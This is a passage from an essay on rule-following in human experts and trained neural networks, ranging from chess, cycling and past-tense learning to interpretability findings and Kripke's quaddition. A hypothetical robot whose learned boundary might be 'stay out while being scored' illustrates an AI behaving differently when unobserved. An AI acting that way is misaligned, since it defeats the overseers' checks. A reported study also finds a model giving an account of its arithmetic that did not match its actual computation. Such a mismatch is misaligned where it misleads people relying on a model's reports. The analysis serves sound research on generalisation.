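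Eventually learners notice more than they can handle, so they choose a plan and use it to decide what to ignore. No manual can list every situation and the plan that suits it. Learners must therefore take responsibility for their choices, and Dreyfus thinks they will improve only if they care how those choices turn out. He cites Patricia Benner's study of student nurses, in which those who avoided emotional involvement stopped improving.

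With further practice, the learner's brain divides situations into finer classes, each with its own response. By one estimate, an expert chess player can distinguish about 100,000 types of position. Dreyfus concludes that an expert normally does not calculate, solve problems, or "even think."

To test this, the brothers asked Julio Kaplan, an international master, to play chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own in a series of games against a slightly weaker master, which suggests he could play well with little conscious analysis. But he was only one player, facing a weaker opponent, and the result does not show that he played as well as he would have with time to think. It also does not rule out unconscious rules, since adding numbers would occupy only his conscious attention.

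### Why expert systems were supposed to fail

The Dreyfuses used their model to explain the disappointing record of expert systems. Engineers built these programs by interviewing experts and turning their answers into rules. If the model is right, experts can report only the rules they used as beginners, so a program that follows those rules will perform like a competent person at best, however fast the computer is.

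In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) gave further evidence that experts do not use rules. Experts act quickly and easily, while expert systems did worse than they did wherever anyone could check the quality of the results. Neural networks had also begun to show some intelligent behaviour without applying any theory of their task. The brothers admitted that the opposing view was "not provably mistaken". The speed of experts does not settle the question, because they, like Ryle's wit, might consult rules too quickly to notice.

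Computers have since become better at chess than any human. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and chess-playing networks came later. Conventional programming can therefore produce expert results in at least one field, but Deep Blue's success is little evidence of how Kasparov chose his moves.

The Dreyfuses were more hopeful about neural networks, because nobody has to supply them with a theory. But they worried that a network might generalise differently from a person. A trained network should treat new cases as it treated old ones of the same type, but its examples do not settle what counts as the same type. If it gives an unexpected answer, we could say that it failed to generalise, or equally that it had been sorting cases by a different standard all along and this case is the first to show the difference.

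They illustrated this with what they called a legend from the early days of neural networks. The army wanted a network that could recognise tanks partly hidden among trees, so researchers trained it on photographs of a wood with and without tanks. It also did well on photographs from the same two sets that it had not seen in training. But it failed completely on new pictures the researchers took in the same wood. Someone eventually noticed that the pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, and that the network had learned to detect shadows.

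The Dreyfuses also had a general argument that did not depend on the legend, which is not evidence. A network has so many adjustable weights that even tens of thousands of examples do not determine them all. Two networks can agree on every training case and disagree completely on new ones because they started with different weights or because their designers represented the input differently. Human experts also learn from different cases in different orders, yet they tend to agree about what to do, and this agreement needs an explanation.

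Experts may remember thousands of past cases and respond to a new situation as they did to the most similar ones. The Dreyfuses objected that this does not explain what makes two cases similar, or what happens when similar cases call for different responses. In their own account, experts start with similar training. Students who learn the same rules and concepts come to notice the same things, and later experience modifies brains that are already alike in important respects. The rules disappear from the expert's thinking but leave an "imprint" on it. The Dreyfuses therefore recommended giving a network some conceptual understanding of its task before training it on large numbers of cases, though they said nobody yet knew how.

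This proposal gives rules a larger role than the slogan "experts do not apply rules" suggests. A porter with twenty years at the hospital may never think about the rule against entering the closed wing. But on this account, he and his colleagues may agree on whether the rule covers an unfamiliar entrance partly because someone once told them all the rule.

### What chess masters can say about their moves

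The philosopher Barbara Montero and the chess master Cory Evans reject the Dreyfuses' account of chess. Gobet's *Three Views on Expertise* (2017) summarises their 2011 paper alongside the Dreyfuses' theory and his own, developed with Philippe Chassy, so he is a party to the dispute. According to Montero and Evans, experts consciously use rules of thumb and can give reasons for their moves. Some of these rules are familiar to beginners, such as "control the centre". Others are highly specific, such as placing the queen's rook on b1 rather than c1 in one variation of the Queen's Gambit.

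Montero and Evans accept that chess masters sometimes see a move instantly. In one of their examples, a player recognises a position as a variation of the Sicilian Defence and immediately sees that a sacrifice on the h-file will lead to checkmate, as it does in positions of that kind. She can still explain why the sacrifice is a good idea. Montero and Evans see no reason to think that players are badly mistaken about their own thinking.

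Montero and Evans also grant that games between grandmasters are often decided by moments when a player breaks one of the specific rules. She cannot learn from the rule itself when to break it. They think she also relies on working out the consequences of possible moves and, to some extent, on intuition. Their position is therefore less extreme than the claim that a grandmaster's skill consists of a list of rules.

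Gobet and Chassy explain intuition as recognition. People can attend to only one thing at a time, and a chess player can examine perhaps ten positions a minute. Experts cope with these limits because they have stored a very large number of chunks, groups of pieces they perceive as a single unit. Forming a new chunk takes about eight seconds, and adding information to an existing one takes about two. Frequently used chunks can develop into templates, which have slots for details that vary from game to game.

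A chunk can also become linked to an action, as in "given an open line, put a rook on it". When the player recognises the pattern, the move comes to mind. She may have learned some of these links as explicit rules and later stopped noticing them, but Gobet and Chassy think she forms others without ever being conscious of them. So they agree with the Dreyfuses that experts often cannot explain a move, but hold that something with the form of a rule produced it. They have also written computer programs that work this way.

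Chess players' accounts of their own thinking are not always reliable. In a 2008 experiment by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, experts looked at a position that had a familiar solution and a better but unusual one. They all found the familiar solution. When the experimenters asked for a better one, the players said they were looking for it, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the familiar one.

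This result counts against Montero and Evans's trust in what players report, at least in some cases. It also shows that a good justification doesn't prove how a player chose a move, since she may give a sound reason that played no part in her decision.

### The 2018 dispute over search

In 2018 Gobet wrote that the Dreyfuses believed that experts neither search through possible moves nor think analytically. He said the brothers had ignored evidence from the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who in the 1940s had strong chess players think aloud while choosing a move. Stuart Dreyfus and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse objected that Gobet had misread the model.

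Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, pointed out that *Mind over Machine* limits its claim that experts do not solve problems to times "when things are proceeding normally". The book also has a section on deliberation, in which a chess master examines sequences of moves and then judges the resulting positions intuitively. Stuart Dreyfus had discussed de Groot's work approvingly in 1982, and had argued there that calculation is not crucial even in chess, since strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds a move.

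Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, was unconvinced. The same book says that an expert's deliberation "does not require calculative problem solving", and that an expert who calculates consciously plays no better than a competent player. Gobet thought these passages contradicted the ones about examining sequences of moves. He also noted that one of de Groot's three positions was quite ordinary, and that several players said it resembled ones they knew. Those players still searched, as did everyone else whose thoughts de Groot recorded in that experiment.

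Dreyfus and Rousse are right that the model allows experts to calculate, so Gobet's one-sentence summary was too simple. But de Groot's evidence is still a problem for the claim that experts stop calculating when a situation is familiar. A defender could reply that de Groot made deliberation more likely by giving his players time to think and asking them to talk, but this protects the model only by defining "normal" situations as those in which the player happens not to deliberate.

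The two sides now agree that masters see promising moves quickly and sometimes check them by calculation. They disagree mainly about whether the checking is part of expertise or a return to less expert thinking. For anyone relying on an expert, it is more useful to know whether the checking prevents mistakes.

### The wrong rule for riding a bicycle

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the cyclist a standard example of tacit knowledge. Most people who can ride a bicycle cannot explain how they keep their balance. Polanyi thought he could. As Gourlay (2005), in *Tacit knowledge*, reports, he said that a cyclist who starts to tip to one side steers into a curve on that side. The radius of the curve, r, should be proportional to the square of the speed, v, divided by the angle of imbalance, α:

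r ∝ v² / α.

Polanyi claimed that cyclists follow this rule without knowing it. The formula does have a basis in physics. For a bicycle leaning at an angle α in a steady turn, the forces balance when

tan α = v² / (g r),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For small angles tan α is nearly equal to α, which gives Polanyi's formula. But this means that anyone who rounds a bend steadily without falling off will fit it, whatever she is doing to stay upright.

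In 1988 Doyle published one of the few studies of what cyclists actually do. Wet tyre tracks on a dry surface show that when riders enter a turn quickly, the front wheel first turns briefly the other way, although most riders believe they begin by steering in the direction they want to go. To go right, the rider steers left for a moment, which moves the wheels out from under her so that the bicycle leans to the right. She can then steer right without toppling outwards. Polanyi's rule for correcting an imbalance therefore doesn't explain how she starts a turn, which requires her to create one.

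The tyre tracks show that a rule can be sound physics and still misdescribe how a skilled person acts, and that riders themselves can be confidently wrong about what they do. They do not quite support Gourlay's conclusion that Polanyi was completely wrong about how cyclists keep their balance, because they concern the start of a turn, and riders may well steer into an unexpected wobble.

The rider may have no such rule in their head. Some researchers explain movement by stored motor programs, which would be internal representations of how to move. Others think much of our coordination arises directly from the body's physical properties and its surroundings, somewhat as Watt's governor steadies a steam engine's speed. They explain the change from walking to running as an automatic result of how our muscles, nerves and skeleton work together. This cannot fully explain skill, because race walkers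 learn to resist the change.

Doyle found the mistake about steering by looking at the start of the turn, where different accounts of what the rider does predict different tracks. Studying a steady bend could not have revealed it, because every successful way of riding fits the formula there.

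## What trained networks learn in place of a stated rule

Doyle had to infer what cyclists do from their tracks. Researchers studying a neural network can also record the activity of every unit, alter it and see what changes. Much of the evidence about whether networks learn rules comes from networks trained to form past tenses, add numbers or play chess. In each case, a network might have learned the rule, a set of examples to compare new cases with, or something else.

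### A network that learned the past tense

Hahn and Chater pointed out that speakers could form the past tense of a new verb either by applying a rule or by copying a similar verb. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland described a network that seemed to do neither. They were arguing against the view that speakers store rules of grammar in a form that only the language-processing parts of the mind can read. They suggested that a mechanism could produce orderly speech with "no explicit representation of the rule". Their example was the honeycomb, which has a regular structure that a rule can describe, even though the hive contains no statement of that rule. They attributed the structure to the forces between balls of wax as they press together.

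The network had 460 input units, each connected to all 460 output units. Each unit stood for a combination of features in three neighbouring sounds. For example, one input unit turned on for "came" and for other words with a vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth. Whenever an output unit was wrongly on or off, the training program slightly adjusted the weights on the connections leading to it. The network used the same 211,600 weights for every verb, so learning one verb affected its answers for others.

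Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten rounds, they added 410 less common verbs, most of them regular. For about the next twenty rounds, the network favoured forms such as "comed" over the irregular forms it had already learned, then gradually recovered. Many children go through a similar phase. By the end of training, the network made almost no mistakes on the 420 verbs.

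Rumelhart and McClelland then tested it on 86 rarer verbs that it had never seen. For 48 of the 72 regular ones, the correct form was the only answer strong enough to count. For another 12, the correct form competed with a wrong one. The network gave only wrong answers for six verbs and no clear answer for the other six, which included "jump". Some of its answers for unseen verbs were:

| Verb | Network's answers | Likely source |
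|---|---|---|
| catch | catched | The regular pattern |
| cling | clinged, clung | The regular pattern and verbs like "sting" |
| slip | slept | Verbs like "sleep" and "keep" |
| type | typted | The regular ending, added twice |
| mail | mailed, membled | The regular pattern for "mailed", nothing obvious for "membled" |

Rumelhart and McClelland conceded that people were unlikely to say "membled", but pointed out that young children also make mistakes. In a classic experiment, children in their first years of school gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51% of the time.

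The network's weights store associations between verbs and their past tenses, and the associations for similar verbs blend and strengthen one another. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore thought it was not quite right to describe the network as either a single large rule for forming past tenses or a set of memorised pairs. It forms a past tense without first classifying the verb as regular or irregular. It tends to add "-ed" because most of the verbs it has learned shifted its weights toward that ending.

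### Pinker and Prince's objections

Two years later, Pinker and Prince published a detailed reply, *On Language and Connectionism*, objecting that the network had not mastered the past tense. Adults can form past tenses without error and recognise their own slips, and a theory of how children learn has to explain how they reach that ability. Pinker and Prince estimated that the network preferred the correct form for only about 67% of verbs. It gave the correct form and no other for the same share of unseen regular verbs.

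They traced many of its failures to the way it represented words. Coding a word as a set of three-sound sequences makes "silt" and "slit" look unrelated, because they share no such sequence. It also gives the same code to two words of Oykangand, an Australian language: "albal", meaning straight, and "albalbal", meaning ramrod straight. The network could also learn to reverse words, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as to repeat them. No known language forms words by reversal, so a theory of language learning should explain why people find it unnatural.

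Another objection was that the regular pattern extends beyond the past tense. The ending "-ed" sounds different in "kicked", "slugged" and "patted", depending on the last sound of the verb. The same three variants appear in adjectives such as "hooked", "horned" and "one-handed", which do not come from past tenses. A single pronunciation rule would cover all these cases, but a network trained only on past tenses would not cover the adjectives.

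Pinker and Prince also denied that the childlike errors favoured networks over rules. To show this, they sketched a simple program that learns rules from pairs of words:

1. From "tip, tipped" it records the rule "add a *t* sound after *p*".
2. From "walk, walked" it records "add a *t* sound after *k*". It merges this with the first rule to cover all consonants of that kind.
3. "Pace, paced" extends the merged rule to every voiceless consonant (one made without vibrating the vocal cords). The rule now has a strength of three, because three verbs have exemplified it.
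4. From "speak, spoke" it records a vowel change between *p* and *k*, with a strength of one.

When the program inflects a verb, all the matching rules compete, and the winner depends on their strength and how closely they match. As the regular rule grows stronger, the program can start producing "speaked" even though it earlier produced "spoke". Further learning would have to sort genuine rules from exceptions. The program therefore makes the same kind of error as the network for much the same reason. Pinker and Prince did not offer it as a serious theory, but it shows that gradual learning and competition are compatible with rules. By the same reasoning, the childlike errors are not evidence for rules either.

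The two accounts do disagree about other things. According to McClelland and Patterson's *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, Pinker's theory predicts that children acquire the regular ending suddenly and apply it uniformly, whatever a verb sounds like or means. It also predicts that damage can disrupt the rule system separately from the memory for irregular verbs. The network account predicts the opposite in each case.

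Even these predictions were hard to use to decide between the theories. In some experiments, people added "-ed" to an odd-sounding invented verb such as "ploamph" as readily as to "plip", which favours a uniform rule. But in 2003 the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes found that people's treatment of invented regular verbs depended on how the verbs sounded. They also explained this with rules, proposing that speakers have many rules for adding "-ed", some more reliable than others. A theory with enough specific rules can make nearly the same predictions as one based on similar examples. Reviewing the debate after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut thought it unclear who had won, but found that the network's core ideas had spread widely in the study of language.

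### Later networks and invented words

Most of the 1986 network's practical failings have since disappeared. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, trained a newer kind of network on about 80% of a list of 4,039 verbs and kept the rest for development and testing. It read each verb one sound at a time, so it could tell "silt" from "slit" and still treat them as similar. It gave the correct past tense for 98.9% of the regular verbs in the test set, and its few mistakes included "drooled" for "drawl". It got only 28.6% of the unseen irregular verbs right, but a person who had never heard "threw" would probably say "throwed" too.

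Kirov and Cotterell were willing to call any system rule-governed if it picks up predictable patterns, and they did not try to settle whether the network used rules. In Hahn and Chater's terms, Kirov and Cotterell's results show a regularity in the network's answers but do not show what inside the network produces it.

They also reported that the network's preferences for invented verbs resembled people's somewhat more closely than those of Albright and Hayes's rule-based program. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, found that this result depended on luck. They trained 20 networks of the same design from different random starting weights, each on one of two similar lists of verbs. All of them learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but their agreement with people's rankings of invented regular verbs ranged from 0.15 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and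 0 is none. Even when they pooled 50 networks, treating each as one participant, the results fit people's answers less well than the rule-based program's did.

The networks nearly always agreed on the most likely past tense of an invented verb, but rarely on the second most likely. Their shared training had determined the networks' answers in common cases and left the less clear ones to chance. The Dreyfuses had predicted something similar when they argued that examples do not determine all of a network's weights.

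The past tense is a poor test of whether a network applies rules or relies on similarities between words, because most English verbs are regular and both methods usually give the same answer. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied how English adjectives form nouns, which varies more. Adjectives ending in "-able" nearly always take "-ity", as in "availability", and those ending in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness". Adjectives ending in "-ive" or "-ous" can take either ending.

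Hofmann and colleagues invented 50 adjectives of each kind and recorded which noun the language model GPT-J assigned the higher probability. They then fitted two simpler programs to word lists from GPT-J's training text. One was Albright and Hayes's rule learner, and the other stored examples and chose the ending whose examples were, in total, most similar to the new adjective. The table shows how often the better version of each program agreed with GPT-J.

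| Ending | Invented adjective | Rule learner | Stored examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | cormasive | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | momogorous | 65.7% | 70.3% |

For the invented word "pepulative", the rule learner chose "pepulativity" because its most reliable matching rule adds "-ity" after "-tive". The version of the example-based program that counted every occurrence of a word chose "pepulativeness", because "manipulativeness" appears 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times. GPT-J also chose "pepulativeness".

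The advantage of stored examples is modest, and for "-ive" its lead over the better rule learner was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues put more weight on a second test, which used real words. If a rule produced every noun from an "-ish" adjective, it should not matter how often the model had seen a particular noun. Yet GPT-J was more confident about common nouns than rare ones, even in the most regular groups. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that it handled none of the groups by rule. That conclusion may be too strong, since a model could have a general mechanism for adding "-ness" and also store common words. But the results show that GPT-J's memory of individual words affects even its most rule-like behaviour.

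People also seem to rely on similarity, but they seem to count each known word once, however common it is. A program that did this best matched the answers of 22 English speakers. GPT-J and the later GPT-4 gave more weight to words that appeared often in their training text, and on the two variable endings GPT-4 agreed with people less than GPT-J did. Both models are old by 2026 standards, so the result may not hold for current ones. Hofmann and colleagues' method also requires access to a model's training text, which the developers of the most capable models do not usually publish.

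### Whether rules are only approximations

Rumelhart and McClelland held that rules describe what a network does closely but imperfectly. Paul Smolensky compared such rules with Newton's mechanics and explained when the description should hold. *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988) discusses a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the current when a resistance increases. The network contains no statement of Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance). Instead it has many soft constraints, each of which favours some combinations of answers and can be overridden by other constraints.

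If the question is consistent and the network has enough time, it settles on exactly the answer that Ohm's law requires. Otherwise, it settles on an answer that satisfies many of the constraints but perhaps not all, so the law describes its behavior only roughly. If Smolensky is right, someone who relies on such a network should expect exceptions mainly when time is short or the question contradicts itself.

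Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that this picture leaves out a basic property of thought, which they called systematicity. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A tourist who has learned sentences from a phrase book may know only one of the two, but no native speaker does. The usual explanation is that people build both thoughts from the same parts, using processes that respond to how the parts fit together.

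A network could have the same ability, but Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that researchers could just as easily train one to represent the first thought and not the second. They argued that if a network builds its representations from reusable parts, it is only a way of running the rule-based system they already believed in, and if it doesn't, its systematicity is a coincidence.

Smolensky replied with a way to build structured representations out of patterns of activity. To represent the thought that John loves the girl, the network multiplies the pattern for "John" by a pattern for the role of lover, does the same for "the girl" and the role of beloved, and adds the results. Swapping the roles gives a different total, and a mathematician can recover the parts from it. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that these parts are not present in the network when it has the thought, so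 they cannot cause anything it does. Smolensky could say that the total pattern is the cause, and that it has its effects because of how the network built it.

Later experiments tested what networks can learn, though they do not settle this metaphysical point. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in 2018 that networks trained on commands such as "walk twice" and "jump" often could not carry out "jump twice". In 2023 they trained a network on a long series of small artificial languages, each with its own invented words, so that it could practise combining new words. The network then interpreted new combinations about as well as people did, getting roughly four in five right. It still failed when the answers had to be longer than any it had practised. Networks can therefore acquire a good deal of systematicity through suitable training. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that people have it without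 such special practice, and that the dilemma still applies to whatever the network learned.

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) makes a related argument about whether a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces. It observes that common sense treats beliefs as separate. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau might have two good reasons to think the butler is lying, one about a closed hotel and one about a cancelled train, and reach his conclusion from only one of them. The paper argues that if memory works like certain networks, in which the same weights store everything at once, then people do not have beliefs as common sense understands them. It takes no position on whether memory does work that way.

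Their argument raises the practical question of whether one can find which part of a trained network produced a particular answer. Arithmetic is a good test case because its correct answers are exact and can be reached in more than one way.

### Two ways of learning to add

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues examined the inner workings of a small network that had learned modular addition. Modular addition works like a clock face, where the count starts again after a fixed number. Here the number was 113, so 70 + 60 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The network trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It first memorised those and failed on the rest. Long after it had stopped making mistakes in training, it began to get the unseen sums right too.

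Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle. It represents each number by the sine and cosine of an angle, and combines two numbers with the standard formula

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching formula for the sine. For 70 + 60 the method works as follows:

1. If the numbers from 0 to 112 go once round the circle, 70 lies 0.619 of the way round and 60 lies 0.531 of the way round.
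2. Adding these gives 1.150 turns. A full turn makes no difference to an angle, so this is the same as 0.150 of a turn, which is where 17 lies.
3. The network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this position. The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all the others.

One circle is not enough, because 18 lies only about three degrees from 17 and scores 0.998. The network also uses circles on which the numbers go round many times. If they go round 52 times, 17 and 18 are about 166 degrees apart, and the score for 18 falls to −0.97. Adding the scores from several circles widens the gap between the correct answer and the others.

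The main network in the study used five circles. Removing any one of them made the network perform much worse, but removing the traces of other circles did no harm. One mechanism therefore produces all the answers, including those for sums outside the training set, as Davies's test for tacit knowledge requires. Yet the network contains no statement of how to add, and few people would have guessed its method from its answers. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed later in 2023 that networks of a slightly different design can learn the same task by another method. An engineer could not tell from perfect performance alone which method a network had learned.

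Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied several models, including GPT-J and versions of Llama 3. They found many individual units that each responded to a simple pattern in the numbers and made certain answers more likely, but no single procedure for a whole operation. One unit might respond when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and another when a number is even. No unit determines the answer alone, but more units support the correct answer than any other.

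Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the models used these units by switching off the ones whose patterns matched a particular problem. The models then did much worse on that problem than when the researchers switched off the same number of other units. The researchers called this set of units a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of rules of thumb. It differs from a stock of memorised sums because each unit applies to many sums, and from Nanda's network because that network used a single mechanism.

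*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, traced how the model added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the total, and another computed the last digit. Suppose the estimate narrows the total to between 88 and 97. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

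Neither part needs to carry a digit from one column to the next. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as the textbooks in its training data would explain the sum. The model could state a correct rule for addition and give the correct answer, but it had not used the rule to get the answer. Chess masters and cyclists can also be wrong about how they do what they do.

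The researchers also found the part that handled the last digit active in texts quite unlike written sums, for example when the model had to predict the year of a journal article from its volume number and the year the journal began. This is some evidence of a common mechanism, though only for one step of addition.

Researchers still dispute how far language models depend on such patchworks. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that GPT-J and two other models represent numbers on a spiral and add them by a method like the one in Nanda's network. This might conflict with Nikankin's account, or the two might describe the same computation at different levels, with many rough units together carrying out a rotation. All these findings concern answers that models give immediately. Current models can also write out a long sum step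 by step, and the written steps then influence what follows.

### Future moves inside a chess network

Conventional chess programs choose a move by searching through sequences of moves and evaluating the positions they lead to. By 2024 some networks played very well without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes one that processes a position once and assigns a probability to each legal move. It solved 93.5% of a set of chess puzzles by always choosing the most probable move. An earlier network by Anian Ruoss and colleagues did equally well but had to evaluate every legal move separately. In one difficult position, Monroe and Chalmers's network gave a probability of 92.8% to the only move that would save a draw. The leading conventional program, Stockfish, had searched 11 billion positions and still calculated that it was winning.

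*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that such a network can represent some of what lies ahead in a game. The researchers studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without the search that the program normally combines with it.

Leela's network has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about a move on the squares involved. To find puzzles that would be hard to solve by simple pattern recognition, they started with 900,000 and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should influence its decision to play the knight to g6.

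Part of the evidence came from a probe, a small separate model that predicts a particular piece of information from a network's activity. Given the destination of the first move, the probe identified with 92% accuracy where the player would move after the opponent's reply. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not simply solving the puzzles itself.

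A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Jenner and colleagues intervened in the network in several ways:

- **Replacing activity on one square:** They changed the board slightly so that a different move became best, and recorded the network's activity. They then inserted the activity for a single square into its processing of the original puzzle. When they did this to the square of the player's second move, the average effect was enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from, say, 50% to 13%. Even the most influential of the unrelated squares would have lowered it only to about 37%.
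- **Cutting one link:** One component often passes information from the square of the player's second move to the square of the first. Setting that single link to zero, out of about 1.5 million, would have lowered the probability from 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the component's other 4,095 links together did much less.
- **Hiding the consequences of a move:** Some components follow the way a particular piece moves. If the player's second move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook components from passing on information from the square where the rook would land. This kind of intervention had an equally large effect in 60% of the puzzles they used for it.

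These results are good evidence that the network represents future moves in the full sense, meaning that something in it stands for a particular future move and later stages use it to choose the current one. The evidence comes only from difficult puzzles that Leela solved, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. They also did not work out the whole procedure or test whether the network compares different lines of play.

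In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested whether the chess network Leela compares alternative lines of play, using 609 puzzles in which it was almost equally likely to choose either of two moves. Disturbing the activity on a square that mattered only later in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if it compares both. Cruz also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, although the probe's accuracy for the fourth was low.

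The network's behaviour varied a good deal with the type of position. For instance, the component that passes information back to the first move mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. Cruz's probes could also read the opponent's replies from the network, but disturbing the squares of those replies had no clear effect of its own, so it is uncertain how, or whether, the network uses that information.

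Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction may matter less than it seems, since a pattern that includes a move two turns away is already about the future. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) found clearer evidence of planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to marked places. They identified the network's internal plans for where to push the boxes, and could make it act on a different plan by changing them.

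Nobody gave Leela's network a procedure for looking ahead. It learned from games that an earlier version of the program had played using search, and representing future moves presumably helped it predict the moves the search had chosen. So a network can represent the things a procedure would deal with even if nobody wrote that procedure into it. The engineers who found no prohibition in Robot B's network therefore could not conclude that it represents only red tape. They would have to look for a representation of the closed wing, for example with a probe, and then check whether changing that representation alters where the robot goes.

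A system may keep to a boundary because of something other than what its network has learned. The chess program Leela never plays an illegal move because it sets the probability of every illegal move to zero before picking one. Its network probably has much of the information it would need to avoid illegal moves, since its input includes which squares a piece could reach from each square. But the program would still avoid them if the network had learned nothing about the rules of chess.

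## Which boundary a trained disposition follows in new cases

Robot B turned away from the closed wing on every trip in its first year. Suppose its engineers scored all those trips and every trip in training. The record then fits at least three boundaries: "stay out of the closed wing", "do not cross red tape" and "stay out of the closed wing while being scored". These boundaries require different behavior only in situations the robot has not yet met.

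| New situation | "Stay out of the wing" | "Do not cross red tape" | "Stay out while being scored" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tape is down on a scored trip | Stays out | May enter | Stays out |
| The tape is up, but scoring has stopped | Stays out | Stays out | May enter |
| Someone tapes off an open ward that needs linen | Delivers the linen | Turns back | Delivers the linen |

The tape is a proxy cue, a feature that accompanies crossings in training but may not elsewhere. Anyone who relies on the robot needs to know what it will do next, and a longer record of the same kind would not help, because all three boundaries would still fit after another thousand scored trips past the tape.

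The engineers could test which boundary the system follows by arranging a trip on which the boundaries require different things, but only for alternatives they have thought of. They might not have thought of "Stay out of the wing until next January", which also fits the record. The Dreyfuses had a similar worry about how networks generalise, and the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more radical version of it about people.

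### Addition and quaddition

Kripke's example, in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, is someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quaddition:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise.

Every answer she has given fits both functions. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, he does not question her memory or her arithmetic, and he agrees that 125 is the sum. She cannot answer him by citing an instruction she gave herself, since he can reinterpret the instruction too.

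A natural answer is that she meant addition because she was disposed to give the sum. She would have said 125 last week if someone had asked. Kripke had three objections to this:

1. Her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, so she has no disposition to add them. A version of quaddition that differs from addition only for those numbers fits her dispositions perfectly.
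2. She may be disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If her dispositions determine what she means, she means an odd function for which 28 is the right answer, and she has made no mistake.
3. A disposition concerns what she will do, whereas a rule concerns what she ought to do. If she meant addition, she should answer 125, whether or not she will.

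The second objection applies to Robot B. If its boundary is whatever it is disposed not to cross, then a robot that drives through the tape in poor light has not crossed its boundary, because the boundary has a gap there when the light is poor. The hospital avoids this absurd result by setting the standard itself, but it still has to find out how closely the robot's dispositions match that standard.

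In the solution he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke gives up the search for a fact that constitutes meaning. On this view, we may say that someone means addition if her answers agree with ours in enough cases. This explains when people are entitled to say it, but their agreement so far also covers only finitely many cases.

### Can dispositions fix the rule?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), in its November 2026 revision, reviews several attempts to defend the appeal to dispositions. In reply to the first objection, Simon Blackburn argued that even a glass has unlimited dispositions. It would break if struck in any of infinitely many locations, even at Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anyone could get it there. In the same way, a person might be disposed to add enormous numbers by repeating the procedures she uses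 for small ones.

Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same glass, but a person who could handle the enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we wouldn't conclude from this that she has the potential to become world champion.

Blackburn's appeal to procedures also assumes too much, because using a procedure is already following a rule. A person's answers so far also fit the procedure for quaddition as well as they fit the one for addition.

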